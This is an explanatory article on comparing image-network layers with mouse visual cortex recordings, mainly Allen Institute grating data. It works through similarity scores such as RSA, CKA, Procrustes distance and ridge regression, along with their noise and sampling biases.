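# Comparing artificial neural networks with recordings from mouse visual cortex using gratings and other shared stimuli

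## What is compared when a network is matched to mouse visual cortex?

To compare an artificial neural network with an animal's visual cortex, researchers give both the same images and test whether the two sets of responses are organised similarly. Image networks are among the few models of vision that take actual pictures as input, so researchers can compare their internal activity with recorded brain activity image by image. Much of the early work used monkeys and people. The mouse became a practical subject once genetic tools and large public recordings were available, especially the recordings from the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle.

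Many of those recordings come from mice viewing static gratings, which are stationary patterns of light and dark stripes. Three numbers specify a grating: its orientation (the angle of the stripes), its spatial frequency (the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field) and its phase (the position of the stripes). The experimenter therefore knows exactly what changed between one grating and the next, and can test whether that change alters the responses of cortex and network in the same way. Photographs are closer to ordinary vision, but nobody can fully list how two photographs differ.

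### The mouse's visual areas and the network's layers

Signals from the mouse's eye pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, to the primary visual cortex (V1, or VISp in the Allen Institute's labels). A V1 neuron responds to light in a limited patch of the visual field, called its receptive field, and many V1 neurons fire most when an edge or stripe in that patch lies at a particular angle. Smaller "higher" visual areas surround V1 and are named for their position. They include the lateromedial (LM), anterolateral (AL), rostrolateral (RL), posteromedial (PM) and anteromedial (AM) areas.

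These areas form a rough hierarchy. Siegle, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Survey of spiking in the mouse visual system reveals functional hierarchy*, checked an ordering based on anatomical wiring against electrical recordings. The ordering starts with the geniculate at the bottom, followed by V1, then LM, RL and AL, with PM and AM at the top. Receptive fields were larger in higher areas (a correlation of 0.97 across six cortical and two thalamic areas), and firing depended less on the phase of a drifting grating (−0.89). A second scheme divides the areas by function. *Diversity of spatiotemporal coding reveals specialized visual processing streams* groups AL, RL, AM and PM as dorsal areas and the laterointermediate and postrhinal areas as ventral, by analogy with primates, where neuroscientists associate the ventral route with recognising objects.

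An image network also has stages, which are layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, or from the image's pixels if it is in the first layer, and then applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs some task, often naming the object in a photograph. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) treats a layer as a function of the stimulus that applies each layer's step in turn, up to and including its own. If *x* is the image and *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are the first three steps, the third layer's output is *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁(*x*))). This list of activations, one per unit, is the layer's representation of the image. Recording from a population of neurons also gives a list, with one firing rate or fluorescence change per neuron, which makes it possible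 to compare the two.

### Why the responses go into a matrix

There is no one-to-one pairing between a network's units and the neurons in a recording. A layer may have a hundred thousand units where a recording has sixty neurons, and which sixty depends on where the electrode went in. A unit's place within its layer is also arbitrary, because shuffling the units along with their connections gives a network that computes exactly the same function. Even two mice do not match cell for cell. Waters, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Biological variation in the sizes, shapes and locations of visual cortical areas*, measured 11 visual areas and found that their locations and sizes differ between animals. Within an area, no atlas identifies which cell in one mouse corresponds to a particular cell in another.

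The mouse and the network receive the same stimuli, so researchers arrange each system's responses in a response matrix, with one row per stimulus and one column per neuron or unit. With *n* stimuli, *p* neurons and *q* network units, the cortex gives an *n* × *p* matrix and the network an *n* × *q* matrix. Row 17 in both matrices contains responses to the same grating. The columns don't correspond across matrices and don't need to. Reordering them in either matrix doesn't affect the comparison, but reordering the rows of only one matrix invalidates it.

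Correlating two columns of such a table shows whether two neurons respond to the same stimuli, while correlating two rows shows whether two stimuli evoke similar patterns across the population. The Allen Institute's *Stimulus Set and Response Analysis* (2017), the technical description of its imaging survey, defines both correlations and describes them as the same calculation with neurons and stimuli exchanged. Most comparisons with networks use the rows. In *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas*, Dyballa, Field and colleagues (2026) used the columns and built an "encoding manifold" from the Allen recordings, a map in which each point is a neuron and neighbouring neurons respond similarly to the same gratings. Several scores turn a pair of matrices into one number. They all start from these tables, but the choice between them matters a good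 deal.

### Tuning and the noise around it

A neuron's column, plotted against one property of the stimulus, is its tuning curve. For orientation the curve typically has a hump at the angle that evokes the largest response, which physiologists call the preferred orientation. A common summary of how sharp the hump is, and one that the Allen Institute uses, is the orientation selectivity index,

$$\mathrm{OSI} = \frac{R_{\mathrm{pref}} - R_{\mathrm{orth}}}{R_{\mathrm{pref}} + R_{\mathrm{orth}}},$$

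where the two terms are the mean responses to the preferred orientation and to the one at right angles to it. A neuron that fires 10 spikes per second at its preferred angle and 2 at the orthogonal one scores 8/12, or 0.67. A neuron that responds equally to both scores 0.

The same grating shown twice to the same mouse evokes different responses, and the difference is often as large as the response itself. Experimenters therefore usually repeat every stimulus many times in random order and average the responses to get a tuning curve. If the fluctuations were independent across trials, averaging 50 trials would reduce the error by a factor of about seven (the square root of 50), and averaging 15 would reduce it by a factor of about four. The actual reduction is smaller because slow changes in the animal's state make neighbouring trials resemble each other. The Allen Institute calculates a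 neuron's reliability by correlating the response traces from every pair of trials at its preferred stimulus, then averaging the correlations. A neuron with low reliability contributes a column that is mostly noise, which no model can match.

Averaging responses over trials also removes the fluctuations that neurons share from trial to trial, leaving only the mean response to each stimulus. These shared fluctuations help determine how well anything downstream could tell two similar gratings apart.

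### Fluorescence and spikes

Nearly all the mouse data come from two recording methods. One is two-photon calcium imaging, which uses mice genetically modified so that their neurons make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires. In the Allen survey the protein is GCaMP6f. A laser microscope films the glow of many neurons at once, at about 30 frames a second, usually in a single plane parallel to the brain's surface. For each neuron, researchers compute ΔF/F, the change in fluorescence from a baseline period divided by the fluorescence during that period.

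Electrodes detect spikes directly. The Neuropixels probe is a thin silicon shank with 960 recording sites, up to 383 of which can be used at once, and it samples the voltage 30,000 times a second. Software then sorts the recorded spikes by waveform into groups, each of which should come from one neuron. Electrophysiologists call each group a unit, but "sorted unit" avoids confusion with the units of a network. A probe passes straight down through the layers of the cortex and into the tissue beneath, whereas an imaging plane extends sideways within one layer.

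Calcium fluorescence is an indirect and slow measure of spiking. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology*, describe it as the result of nonlinearities and low-pass filtering, so a burst adds more to the signal than its number of spikes would suggest, and quick changes blur. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*, compared the Allen Institute's own imaging and electrode data on shared stimuli. The two methods gave similar results for which stimuli neurons prefer but different results for how many neurons respond and how selective they are, so the choice of method can by itself change a similarity score.

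### The two Allen surveys

The imaging survey came first, and its data have been public since 2016. Its basic unit is the experiment, which the Allen Brain Observatory's *Neuronal Response* defines as one mouse imaged at one depth in one visual area over three one-hour sessions. The survey covers six areas (V1, LM, AL, RL, PM and AM) and four cortical layers. Its first full analysis included nearly 60,000 neurons from 243 adult mice, and *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* (de Vries, Siegle and colleagues, 2023) gives the eventual total as over 63,000 neurons from 14 transgenic lines. Because each experiment images one plane in one area, comparing V1 with AM in these data generally also means comparing different mice.

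The Neuropixels survey, public since October 2019, removes that problem. Siegle and colleagues inserted up to six probes into each mouse, aimed at the same six cortical areas. The probes went as deep as 3.5 millimetres and also reached two visual nuclei of the thalamus. The researchers kept 58 of 87 experiments. The average experiment yielded 682 sorted units, about 56 per visual area. More than 40,000 sorted units across the survey passed quality control.

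Only some of these mice saw static gratings. Each mouse in the Neuropixels survey saw one of two stimulus sets, according to the Allen course page *Visual Stimuli*. Brain Observatory 1.1 includes static gratings, while Functional Connectivity omits them and shows fewer stimuli with more repeats. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) uses every Brain Observatory 1.1 session and reports 32 of them. At 56 sorted units per area and session, pooling the sessions gives roughly 1,800 columns for an area.

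The study pools neurons across mice, using responses to drifting gratings and a movie. It excludes sorted units with too many spikes implausibly close together, units that disappear for part of the session, and units with very small waveforms. It then combines the remaining units from all 32 sessions into one table per area. The tables keep the time course of each response in 50-millisecond bins, whereas a plain response matrix has a single number. Combining neurons from different brains does little harm when comparing mean responses, since every mouse saw the same stimuli, but shared fluctuations between neurons can't be measured across animals.

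### The static-gratings protocol

The static gratings fill the whole screen and have a sinusoidal profile, so that brightness rises and falls smoothly across the stripes. The Allen Institute used

- 6 orientations: 0°, 30°, 60°, 90°, 120° and 150°;
- 5 spatial frequencies: 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32 cycles per degree;
- 4 phases: 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 of a cycle.

Every combination occurs, which makes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 conditions, all at 80% contrast. Each grating stays on the screen for 250 milliseconds, with no grey interval before the next. Each condition appears about 50 times, in random order, and roughly once every 25 gratings a blank sweep of uniform grey takes a grating's place. The Allen Brain Observatory's *Visual Stimulus* page gives the repeat count as 50. At that count, the 6,000 gratings last 25 minutes and the 240 blanks add one more, which matches the 26 minutes that the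 Allen Institute states for the stimulus. The gratings in the Neuropixels survey have the same orientations, spatial frequencies, phases and duration, and each session comes with a table of every presentation from which a user can count the repeats.

Orientation stops at 150° because a grating turned by 180° has stripes at the original angle again. The spatial frequencies double at each step, from 0.02 cycles per degree, where one light-dark cycle spans 50° of the mouse's view, to 0.32, where it spans about 3°. The screen is 15 centimetres from the eye and covers 120° from side to side, so it fits about 2.4 cycles of the coarsest grating and 38 of the finest. At this short distance the stripes would appear to shrink towards the edges of the screen, so a spherical warp corrects for this. Changing the phase slides the stripes sideways, and a change from 0 to 0.5 swaps the light and dark stripes.

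The gratings shared the mice's time with other stimuli. In the imaging survey these were the main ones, besides five-minute stretches of plain grey to capture spontaneous activity:

| Stimulus | What varies | Time on screen | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static gratings | 6 orientations, 5 spatial frequencies, 4 phases | 0.25 s | about 50 |
| Drifting gratings | 8 directions, 5 speeds from 1 to 15 cycles per second | 2 s, then 1 s grey | 15 |
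| Natural scenes | 118 greyscale photographs | 0.25 s | about 50 |
| Natural movies | 3 clips from the film *Touch of Evil* | 30 or 120 s | 10 in a row |
| Locally sparse noise | positions of black and white squares on grey | 0.25 s | about 115 per position and colour |

The Neuropixels stimulus set with static gratings omits the sparse noise and adds brief full-screen flashes and small patches of drifting grating at 81 positions for locating receptive fields. The natural scenes are useful alongside the gratings because both have the same timing and, in the imaging survey, were shown in the same session.

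### One grating, one neuron, one network unit

This example uses invented numbers but follows the Allen Institute's steps. A V1 neuron is shown a grating at 30°, 0.04 cycles per degree and phase 0.25. Its fluorescence averages 200 in arbitrary units in the second before the grating appears and 214 in the half second after onset, so its response on this trial is (214 − 200)/200 = 0.07. On the next two presentations of the same grating, the responses are 0.01 and −0.02. The mean over some 50 trials is 0.04, which goes into the neuron's column, in the row for this grating. The other 119 rows hold the neuron's mean responses to the other 119 gratings.

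Each grating lasts a quarter of a second, so the one-second baseline spans the four previous gratings and the half-second response window includes the next one. The Allen Institute chose the long response window because GCaMP6f is slow, and relies on the random order to even out the influence of neighbouring gratings over 50 trials. This works for the mean, but the neighbours still add noise to every trial. The calculation is simpler with electrodes, where Siegle and colleagues count the spikes while the stimulus is on the screen. A neuron firing at 8 spikes per second produces an average of two spikes in 250 milliseconds, so individual trials give counts such as 0, 1, 2 or 3, and repeats are needed here too.

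A program draws the same grating as an array of pixels and passes it through the network's layers. If a unit in the chosen layer has an activation of 1.3, that number goes into the unit's column in the same row. A trained network normally gives the same activation every time it receives the same image, so one presentation is enough.

Building the network's response matrix involves more decisions than building the mouse's, though it looks easier. The analyst must choose how many degrees of the mouse's visual field the image width represents. If it represents the full 120°, the finest grating has 38 cycles across the image. An image 224 pixels wide can hold them, but one 64 pixels wide cannot, because it has fewer than two pixels per cycle. The analyst must also decide how to handle phase. Many image networks are convolutional, which means that each layer applies the same filter at every position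 of the image. Under a full-screen grating, copies of a filter at different positions receive the same stripes at different phases. Keeping every copy gives many columns that differ mainly in phase, while averaging over positions gives a few columns from which phase has nearly disappeared. Both are legitimate response matrices for the same layer, but they may well score differently against the same neurons.

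### What the recordings leave out

Both surveys leave out most of the visual cortex. Siegle and colleagues note that they sampled only 6 of the 16 known visual areas of the mouse cortex, and the surveys targeted none of the areas that *Diversity of spatiotemporal coding* classes as ventral. Within the sampled areas, the probes miss more than half of the cells near them. In their comparison of recording methods, Siegle and colleagues estimated that a probe yields 42,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of tissue within its range, where anatomists count about 90,000 excitatory neurons. The missing cells are disproportionately quiet ones, because sorting software needs spikes to identify a cell. Imaging does find quiet cells, but only those that make the fluorescent protein and lie in the chosen plane. Many imaged cells also add little to a comparison, since the largest functional class in the imaging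 survey responded reliably to none of the stimuli. That class made up a larger share of the cells in higher areas.

The stimuli are also a small selection. All 120 gratings are grey, fill the screen, have the same contrast and last a quarter of a second. The responses to them therefore don't show how the cortex responds to colour, faint patterns or objects of limited size.

The neural responses also depend on the state of the animal. The mice were awake and head-fixed, had no task, and could run freely on a disc. The experimenters recorded running speed and pupil size but did not control them. Siegle and colleagues found that neurons were on average slightly less responsive and slightly more selective while the mouse ran, and that mice ran more in the electrode sessions than in the imaging ones. An analyst can separate running from resting trials, as the Allen Institute does with a threshold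 of 1 centimetre per second, but a mouse that runs a fifth of the time leaves only about ten running trials per grating. Recent stimuli also affect the responses. de Vries and colleagues describe a reanalysis of the Neuropixels data in which one presentation of a grating reduced the cortical response to the same stimulus up to eight trials later. A standard image network's response depends only on the grating, but it is compared with a neural response averaged over whatever states the animal passed through.

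### Prediction, comparison and mechanism

Researchers use a pair of response matrices for three different purposes, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The least demanding comparison is prediction. The analyst uses some of the stimuli to fit weights that predict the neurons' responses from those of a network layer, then tests the weights on the remaining stimuli. A good result means that the layer contains the information needed to predict the neurons' responses, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The fit can give little or no weight to most of the layer's units, and a network that predicts the cortex well may not be predictable from the cortex.

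Comparing representations is stricter than regression. The analyst fits no weights to individual neurons and checks whether gratings that evoke similar activity patterns in the cortex also do so in the network. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, of which 10 respond to orientation just as the cortex does and 990 respond only to phase. A regression can rely on the 10 and predict the cortical responses to orientation very well. A comparison of the whole representations would show little similarity, because phase dominates the network's. Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the researcher wants to predict neural responses or to describe which stimuli a population represents as similar.

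A claim of shared mechanism goes further than both, because it holds that the network produces its responses in something like the way the cortex does. Matching matrices are not enough to establish this. Suppose a neuron has the tuning curve *R*(θ) and a network unit has the curve *R*(θ) + *a* sin 6θ. At 0°, 30°, 60° and every other orientation in the protocol, sin 6θ is zero, so the neuron and the unit have identical columns whatever the size of *a*. Halfway between the sampled angles, their responses differ by |*a*|, and at the sampled angles themselves, a small rotation of the grating changes their responses by different amounts. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani make the more general point that two representations may align in their activity and still differ in their sensitivity to small changes in the stimulus.

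It is also hard to rank the candidate networks by their scores. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), which uses functional brain imaging, reports that standard benchmarks have little power to separate models with similar alignment scores. If several networks with different designs fit the recordings about equally well, the fit gives no reason to attribute any one design to the cortex. Evidence for a mechanism has to come from tests on which the networks' predictions differ, such as stimuli chosen to produce different responses in each network, or experiments that silence particular cells and compare the effect with that of removing their supposed counterparts from the network.

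## How is the similarity of two sets of responses scored?

Two populations can carry the same information even if their neurons are labelled differently, fire at different rates, or combine signals in different proportions. Any similarity score is sensitive to some of these differences but not others. Most comparisons between networks and cortex use one of four scores: representational similarity analysis, centred kernel alignment, Procrustes distance or regression mapping. These scores give very different results on the example below, which is small enough to check by hand.

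System A has two units, system B has three, and both see the same three gratings.

| | A's responses | B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Grating 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Grating 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Grating 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 4) |

B's first two units copy A's. Its third unit responds weakly to gratings 1 and 2 and strongly to grating 3.

In the formulas, *X* and *Y* are the two response matrices after centring, which means subtracting each column's mean over the stimuli. Centring turns A's rows into (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0), and B's into (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (0, 0, 2).

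### Representational similarity analysis

RSA compares distances between stimuli. Within each system, the analyst computes the distance between the responses to every pair of stimuli, then correlates the two lists of distances:

$$d^X_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}\left(d^X, d^Y\right).$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the row of responses to stimulus *i*. With *n* stimuli there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 7,140 for the 120 Allen gratings.

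In system A, gratings 1 and 2 are √8 ≈ 2.83 apart, and grating 3 is √2 ≈ 1.41 from each of them. In system B, gratings 1 and 2 are also 2.83 apart, but grating 3 is √11 ≈ 3.32 from each. The distances are ranked from smallest to largest, and ties share a rank. For the pairs 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, the ranks are 3, 1.5, 1.5 in A and 1, 2.5, 2.5 in B. The rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible value, and the ordinary correlation of the distances is also −1.

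RSA requires choosing two functions, which *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes as an inner function for comparing stimuli and an outer function for comparing the resulting lists. If the inner function is Euclidean distance, rotating the responses, shifting them, or multiplying them all by one positive number doesn't change the score. If the outer function is a rank correlation, stretching the distances doesn't change the score either, as long as their order stays the same.

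Many studies instead use correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between two activity patterns across units. This version is sensitive to rotation, because correlation subtracts each pattern's mean over units and a rotation can change that mean. For example, A's first two patterns, (2, 0) and (0, 2), have a correlation of −1 and a correlation distance of 2. Rotating both by 60° gives (1, 1.73) and (−1.73, 1), which have a correlation of +1 and a distance of 0. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, correctly call this version sensitive to rotation, while Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, treat it as unaffected. Cosine distance doesn't subtract the mean, so rotation leaves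 it unchanged.

### Linear centred kernel alignment

CKA starts from a table of similarities between stimuli. For each system the analyst multiplies the centred matrix by its own transpose, so that entry (*i*, *j*) is the sum over units of the response to stimulus *i* times the response to stimulus *j*:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(L^2)}}, \qquad K = XX^\top,\quad L = YY^\top.$$

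The numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. For the two toy systems,

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 & 0\\ -2 & 2 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 & -2\\ -1 & 3 & -2\\ -2 & -2 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The products sum to 6 + 2 + 2 + 6 = 16. The squared entries of *K* sum to 16 and those of *L* sum to 52, so CKA is 16/√(16 × 52) ≈ 0.55.

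CKA stays the same when responses are rotated, shifted or uniformly scaled, but changes when some directions are stretched more than others. It is closely related to RSA, because centring a table of squared Euclidean distances over both rows and columns and multiplying by −½ gives exactly *K*. Wu and colleagues describe the two scores as equivalent under suitable centring. The usual form of RSA omits this centring, which is enough to account for the difference between −1 and 0.55.

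### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance comes from the statistics of shape. The analyst rotates or reflects one cloud of response patterns until it lies as close as possible to the other, then measures what mismatch remains:

$$\mathcal{P}(X,Y) = \min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert X - YR \rVert_F.$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. If one system has fewer units, its matrix is padded with columns of zeros to match the other's width. For A and B, no rotation gives a smaller distance than one that lines up the copied units, so the whole distance comes from B's third unit. Its centred responses are −1, −1 and 2, whose squares sum to 6, so the distance is √6 ≈ 2.45.

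The raw Procrustes distance grows with firing rates. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) lists Procrustes as rotation-invariant but not scale-invariant. Many analysts remove the dependence on scale by first dividing each centred matrix by its overall size. The distance then ranges from 0 to √2, and the distance between A and B is 0.86. Some studies report one minus this distance, which is 0.14 here.

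### Regression mapping

Regression predicts one system's responses from the other's. Usually a penalty keeps the weights *W* small, a method called ridge regression:

$$\min_{W} \lVert Y - XW \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2.$$

The penalty, or something like it, is necessary when a layer has 100,000 units and the experiment has 120 gratings, because infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. The mapping score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, or the share of variance explained (*R*²), averaged over the target neurons.

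If system B contains copies of system A's two units plus a third unit that A cannot predict, B predicts A perfectly by giving each unit's copy a weight of 1 and the other units a weight of 0. In the other direction, A predicts two of B's units perfectly and explains none of the variance in the third, for an average *R*² of 0.67. Without a penalty on the weights, any invertible linear map of the predicting system leaves the score unchanged, because the fitted weights undo it. With a penalty, only rotation is guaranteed to leave the score unchanged. Mixing the target neurons generally changes the score, because the score averages the *R*² of individual neurons.

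| Score | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance, ranks | unchanged | unchanged | can change | −1 |
| RSA, correlation distance | can change | unchanged | can change | undefined |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | can change | 0.55 |
| Procrustes distance, raw | unchanged | changes | can change | 2.45 |
| Procrustes distance, normalised | unchanged | unchanged | can change | 0.86 |
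| Regression without penalty (changes to the predictor) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | *R*² of 1 from B to A, 0.67 from A to B |

Correlation distance has no value here because A responds to grating 3 with (1, 1), a pattern with no variation across units.

Some studies also use canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It finds weighted sums of *both* systems' responses that correlate as strongly as possible, so applying an invertible linear map to either set of responses doesn't change the score.

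### Why the same responses score −1 and 1

B contains everything in A, so B predicts A perfectly. RSA depends on how the pairs of gratings rank by distance, and B's third unit reverses that ranking. The CKA score falls between the other two because A and B share one direction of variation, the difference between gratings 1 and 2, but B also has a stronger direction that A lacks.

RSA and CKA depend heavily on the strength of that extra direction. Researchers often rescale every unit to the same variance before scoring. Here, that shrinks the responses of B's third unit by a factor of √3, which brings grating 3 closer to the other two than they are to each other. RSA jumps from −1 to +1 and CKA rises to 0.89, while B still predicts A perfectly. Doubling the third unit's responses instead leaves RSA at −1 and lowers CKA to 0.16. Duplicating a unit has the same effect as raising its gain. *Contravariance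 Theory* (2026) makes the general point about RSA that two systems with the same response axes, but different numbers of units on each axis, can have arbitrarily different tables of distances.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) instead defines two representations as similar when they contain exactly the same information about the input. Without noise, A and B fully meet this definition, because each gives a different response to each of the three gratings.

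### The scores as agreement between linear readouts

A linear readout adds up its inputs with fixed weights, as a downstream neuron might. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that several similarity scores measure how well the best linear readouts of two systems agree.

Linear CKA is the average agreement between optimal readouts of two systems, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each readout is fitted to a target *z*, which assigns one number to each stimulus, such as +1 for one grating and −1 for another. The optimal weights maximise the match between readout and target, minus a penalty on the size of the weights. The optimal readout of *X* is then proportional to *Kz* and that of *Y* to *Lz*. Multiplying the two readouts stimulus by stimulus and summing gives *z*ᵀ*KLz*. Averaging this over random targets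 whose values are uncorrelated and have unit variance gives tr(*KL*), the numerator of CKA. Penalising the variance of the readout instead of the size of its weights gives a score based on CCA.

The toy systems show how this works. For the target (1, −1, 0), which separates grating 1 from grating 2, both *Kz* and *Lz* equal (4, −4, 0), so the readouts agree exactly. For (−1, −1, 2), which separates grating 3 from the others, *Kz* is zero and *Lz* is (−6, −6, 12). A has no linear readout for this task, and B has a strong one. The multipliers 4 and 4 on the first task, and 0 and 6 on the second, reproduce the score:

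$$\frac{4\times 4 + 0\times 6}{\sqrt{4^2+0^2}\,\sqrt{4^2+6^2}} = \frac{16}{\sqrt{16 \times 52}} \approx 0.55.$$

Harvey and colleagues also related Procrustes distance to readouts. Suppose each system's similarity table has diagonal entries that sum to 1, and let *D*² be the average squared difference between the readouts. Then

$$\frac{\mathcal{P}^4}{r} \le D^2 \le \frac{4\mathcal{P}^2 - \mathcal{P}^4}{r},$$

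where *r* is roughly the number of dimensions over which the two similarity tables differ. A small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts on average. The reverse fails when *r* is large, because many small differences in shape can add up to a large Procrustes distance and barely affect the average readout.

Averaging over random targets limits what the result means for an animal. The targets include every arbitrary labelling of the gratings, such as +1 for 60 gratings chosen at random and −1 for the rest, and a mouse has no obvious use for most of them. Harvey and colleagues suggest that fixed sets of targets could suit particular comparisons. A linear readout of the whole stimulus set also reveals little about how well a population separates two nearly identical gratings. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani set out to measure this with a score based on sensitivity.

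### Held-out stimuli and the noise ceiling

Testing a regression on held-out stimuli shows whether it fits only its training data. In the toy example, the smallest weights that predict A from B on gratings 1 and 3 predict a response of (1.64, 0.36) to grating 2, but A's response is (0, 2). Correct weights exist, but two gratings are too few to determine them.

With a controlled stimulus family, the score also depends on which stimuli are held out. If the analyst holds out gratings at random, most of them differ only in phase from a grating in the training set, and the responses of a neuron insensitive to phase are then easy to predict. Holding out all 20 gratings at one orientation is a harder test, because the regression must predict responses to an orientation absent from the training set. RSA, CKA and Procrustes as defined above have no mapping to test on new stimuli. But an analyst who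 uses any of them to pick the best of 50 layers should pick the layer on one set of stimuli and report its score on another.

Even a perfect model can't predict noise, so a raw score of 0.5 may be poor for one neuron and excellent for another. To find out which, the analyst splits the repeats of each grating into two halves, averages each half, and correlates the two tuning curves to get the split-half reliability, *r*. A standard correction for using only half the trials estimates the reliability of the full average as 2*r*/(1 + *r*). The square root of this estimate is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation expected from a noiseless, perfect model.

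Suppose the two halves of a neuron's responses correlate at 0.6. The average over all presentations then has a reliability of 1.2/1.6 = 0.75 and a ceiling of √0.75 ≈ 0.87. A model that correlates with the neuron at 0.52 reaches 0.52/0.87, or 60% of the ceiling. Dividing by the ceiling is risky for unreliable neurons. At a split-half correlation of 0.1 the ceiling is 0.43, so the division more than doubles any error in the raw score, and the ceiling itself is uncertain. Studies often drop such neurons, and the choice of cut-off can change the average score. The ceiling also depends on how the responses are split, because comparing the first half of a session with the second treats slow changes in tuning as noise, while comparing odd with even presentations mostly does not.

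Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, use other animals as the reference. They argue that a good model should map onto an animal's responses as well as another animal's responses do, using the same kind of mapping. They also require the mapping to work in both directions, as it would between two animals. In the toy example, mapping from A to B would reveal B's third unit, which a regression from B to A misses.

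*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) uses a regression score corrected for the noise ceiling as its main measure and adds RSA and CKA as checks. It does not correct the RSA and CKA scores for noise, and it keeps its earlier assignment of layers when computing them, so the absolute values of the three scores are not comparable.

### Bias from few stimuli and few neurons

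CKA as defined above can be high for pure noise. Every stimulus is similar to itself, so the diagonals of *K* and *L* hold large positive numbers even when the responses are random, and they raise the numerator. For two independent random matrices with *n* stimuli and *p* and *q* columns, the expected score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/p)(1+n/q)}}.$$

With 120 gratings, 56 neurons and 1,000 network units, this score is 0.53. Pooling sessions to reach 1,800 neurons raises it to 0.91. An area can therefore appear to match a network better just because experimenters recorded more of its neurons.

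Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with brain scans of three people viewing 720 pictures, then shuffled the rows of the brain data so that responses no longer matched the right pictures. For the primary visual cortex, uncorrected centred kernel alignment (CKA) was only slightly higher with the correct order than with the shuffled one. A debiased version, which sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match, gave a positive score for the correct order and about zero for shuffled or random data. It also showed the familiar pattern in which early visual areas match early layers, which the uncorrected score obscured. Debiased CKA showed no alignment between the networks and magnetic recordings of brain activity. Murphy and colleagues recommend reporting shuffled and random controls alongside any score.

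Removing the diagonals corrects for the small number of stimuli, but not for the small number of neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that the debiased score is then too *low*. When each neuron has equal variance, it is on average the true value multiplied by about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{p}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{q}\right)}},$$

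where γ is the effective number of dimensions that a population's responses occupy. If both populations have 20 such dimensions and are in truth perfectly aligned, 56 neurons against 1,000 units would score about 0.86, and 10 neurons about 0.58. Murphy and colleagues took the score of zero for random data as evidence that debiased CKA no longer depends on the number of neurons. Chun and colleagues reply that this holds only when the true similarity is zero, since multiplying zero by any factor leaves zero.

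Their own estimator also drops the terms in which a neuron is paired with itself. They tested it on electrode recordings from two monkeys by comparing two separate sets of electrodes in the same area of the same animal, where the score should average 1. The older estimators gave scores well below 1 that depended on the number of electrodes, while the new one came close to 1 even with few electrodes. Its scores between the two animals were about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 (an intermediate area) and 0.3 for the inferotemporal cortex, at the top of the ventral route. Network layers matched V1 better than inferotemporal cortex in absolute terms, but they matched all three areas about equally well relative to the match between animals.

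The correction assumes that the recorded neurons are a random sample of the population. Mouse recordings don't sample neurons randomly because the recording method tends to miss some cells, and no adjustment to the formula can correct for their absence.

Noise also biases RSA, because it makes any two average responses differ, even when the population's true mean responses are identical. If each of 60 neurons has a trial-to-trial variance of 2 and each grating has 50 repeats, noise adds 2 × 60 × 2/50 = 4.8 to every squared distance. Neurons usually vary more when they fire more, so the bias is larger for gratings that evoke strong responses. This can change the ranks of the distances, whereas an equal addition to every pair would not. A standard remedy is to estimate the difference between two responses separately from each half of the trials and multiply the two estimates. Independent noise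 then cancels on average, and the estimated squared distance can be negative. Chun and colleagues note that RSA also ignores the effect of sampling few neurons, and that their correction could be extended to RSA.

### Do different scores rank models alike?

In 2021, *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* pointed out that common scores disagreed even on whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. In more recent tests, scores that preserve distances between stimuli agree considerably with one another, but much less with the flexible mappings.

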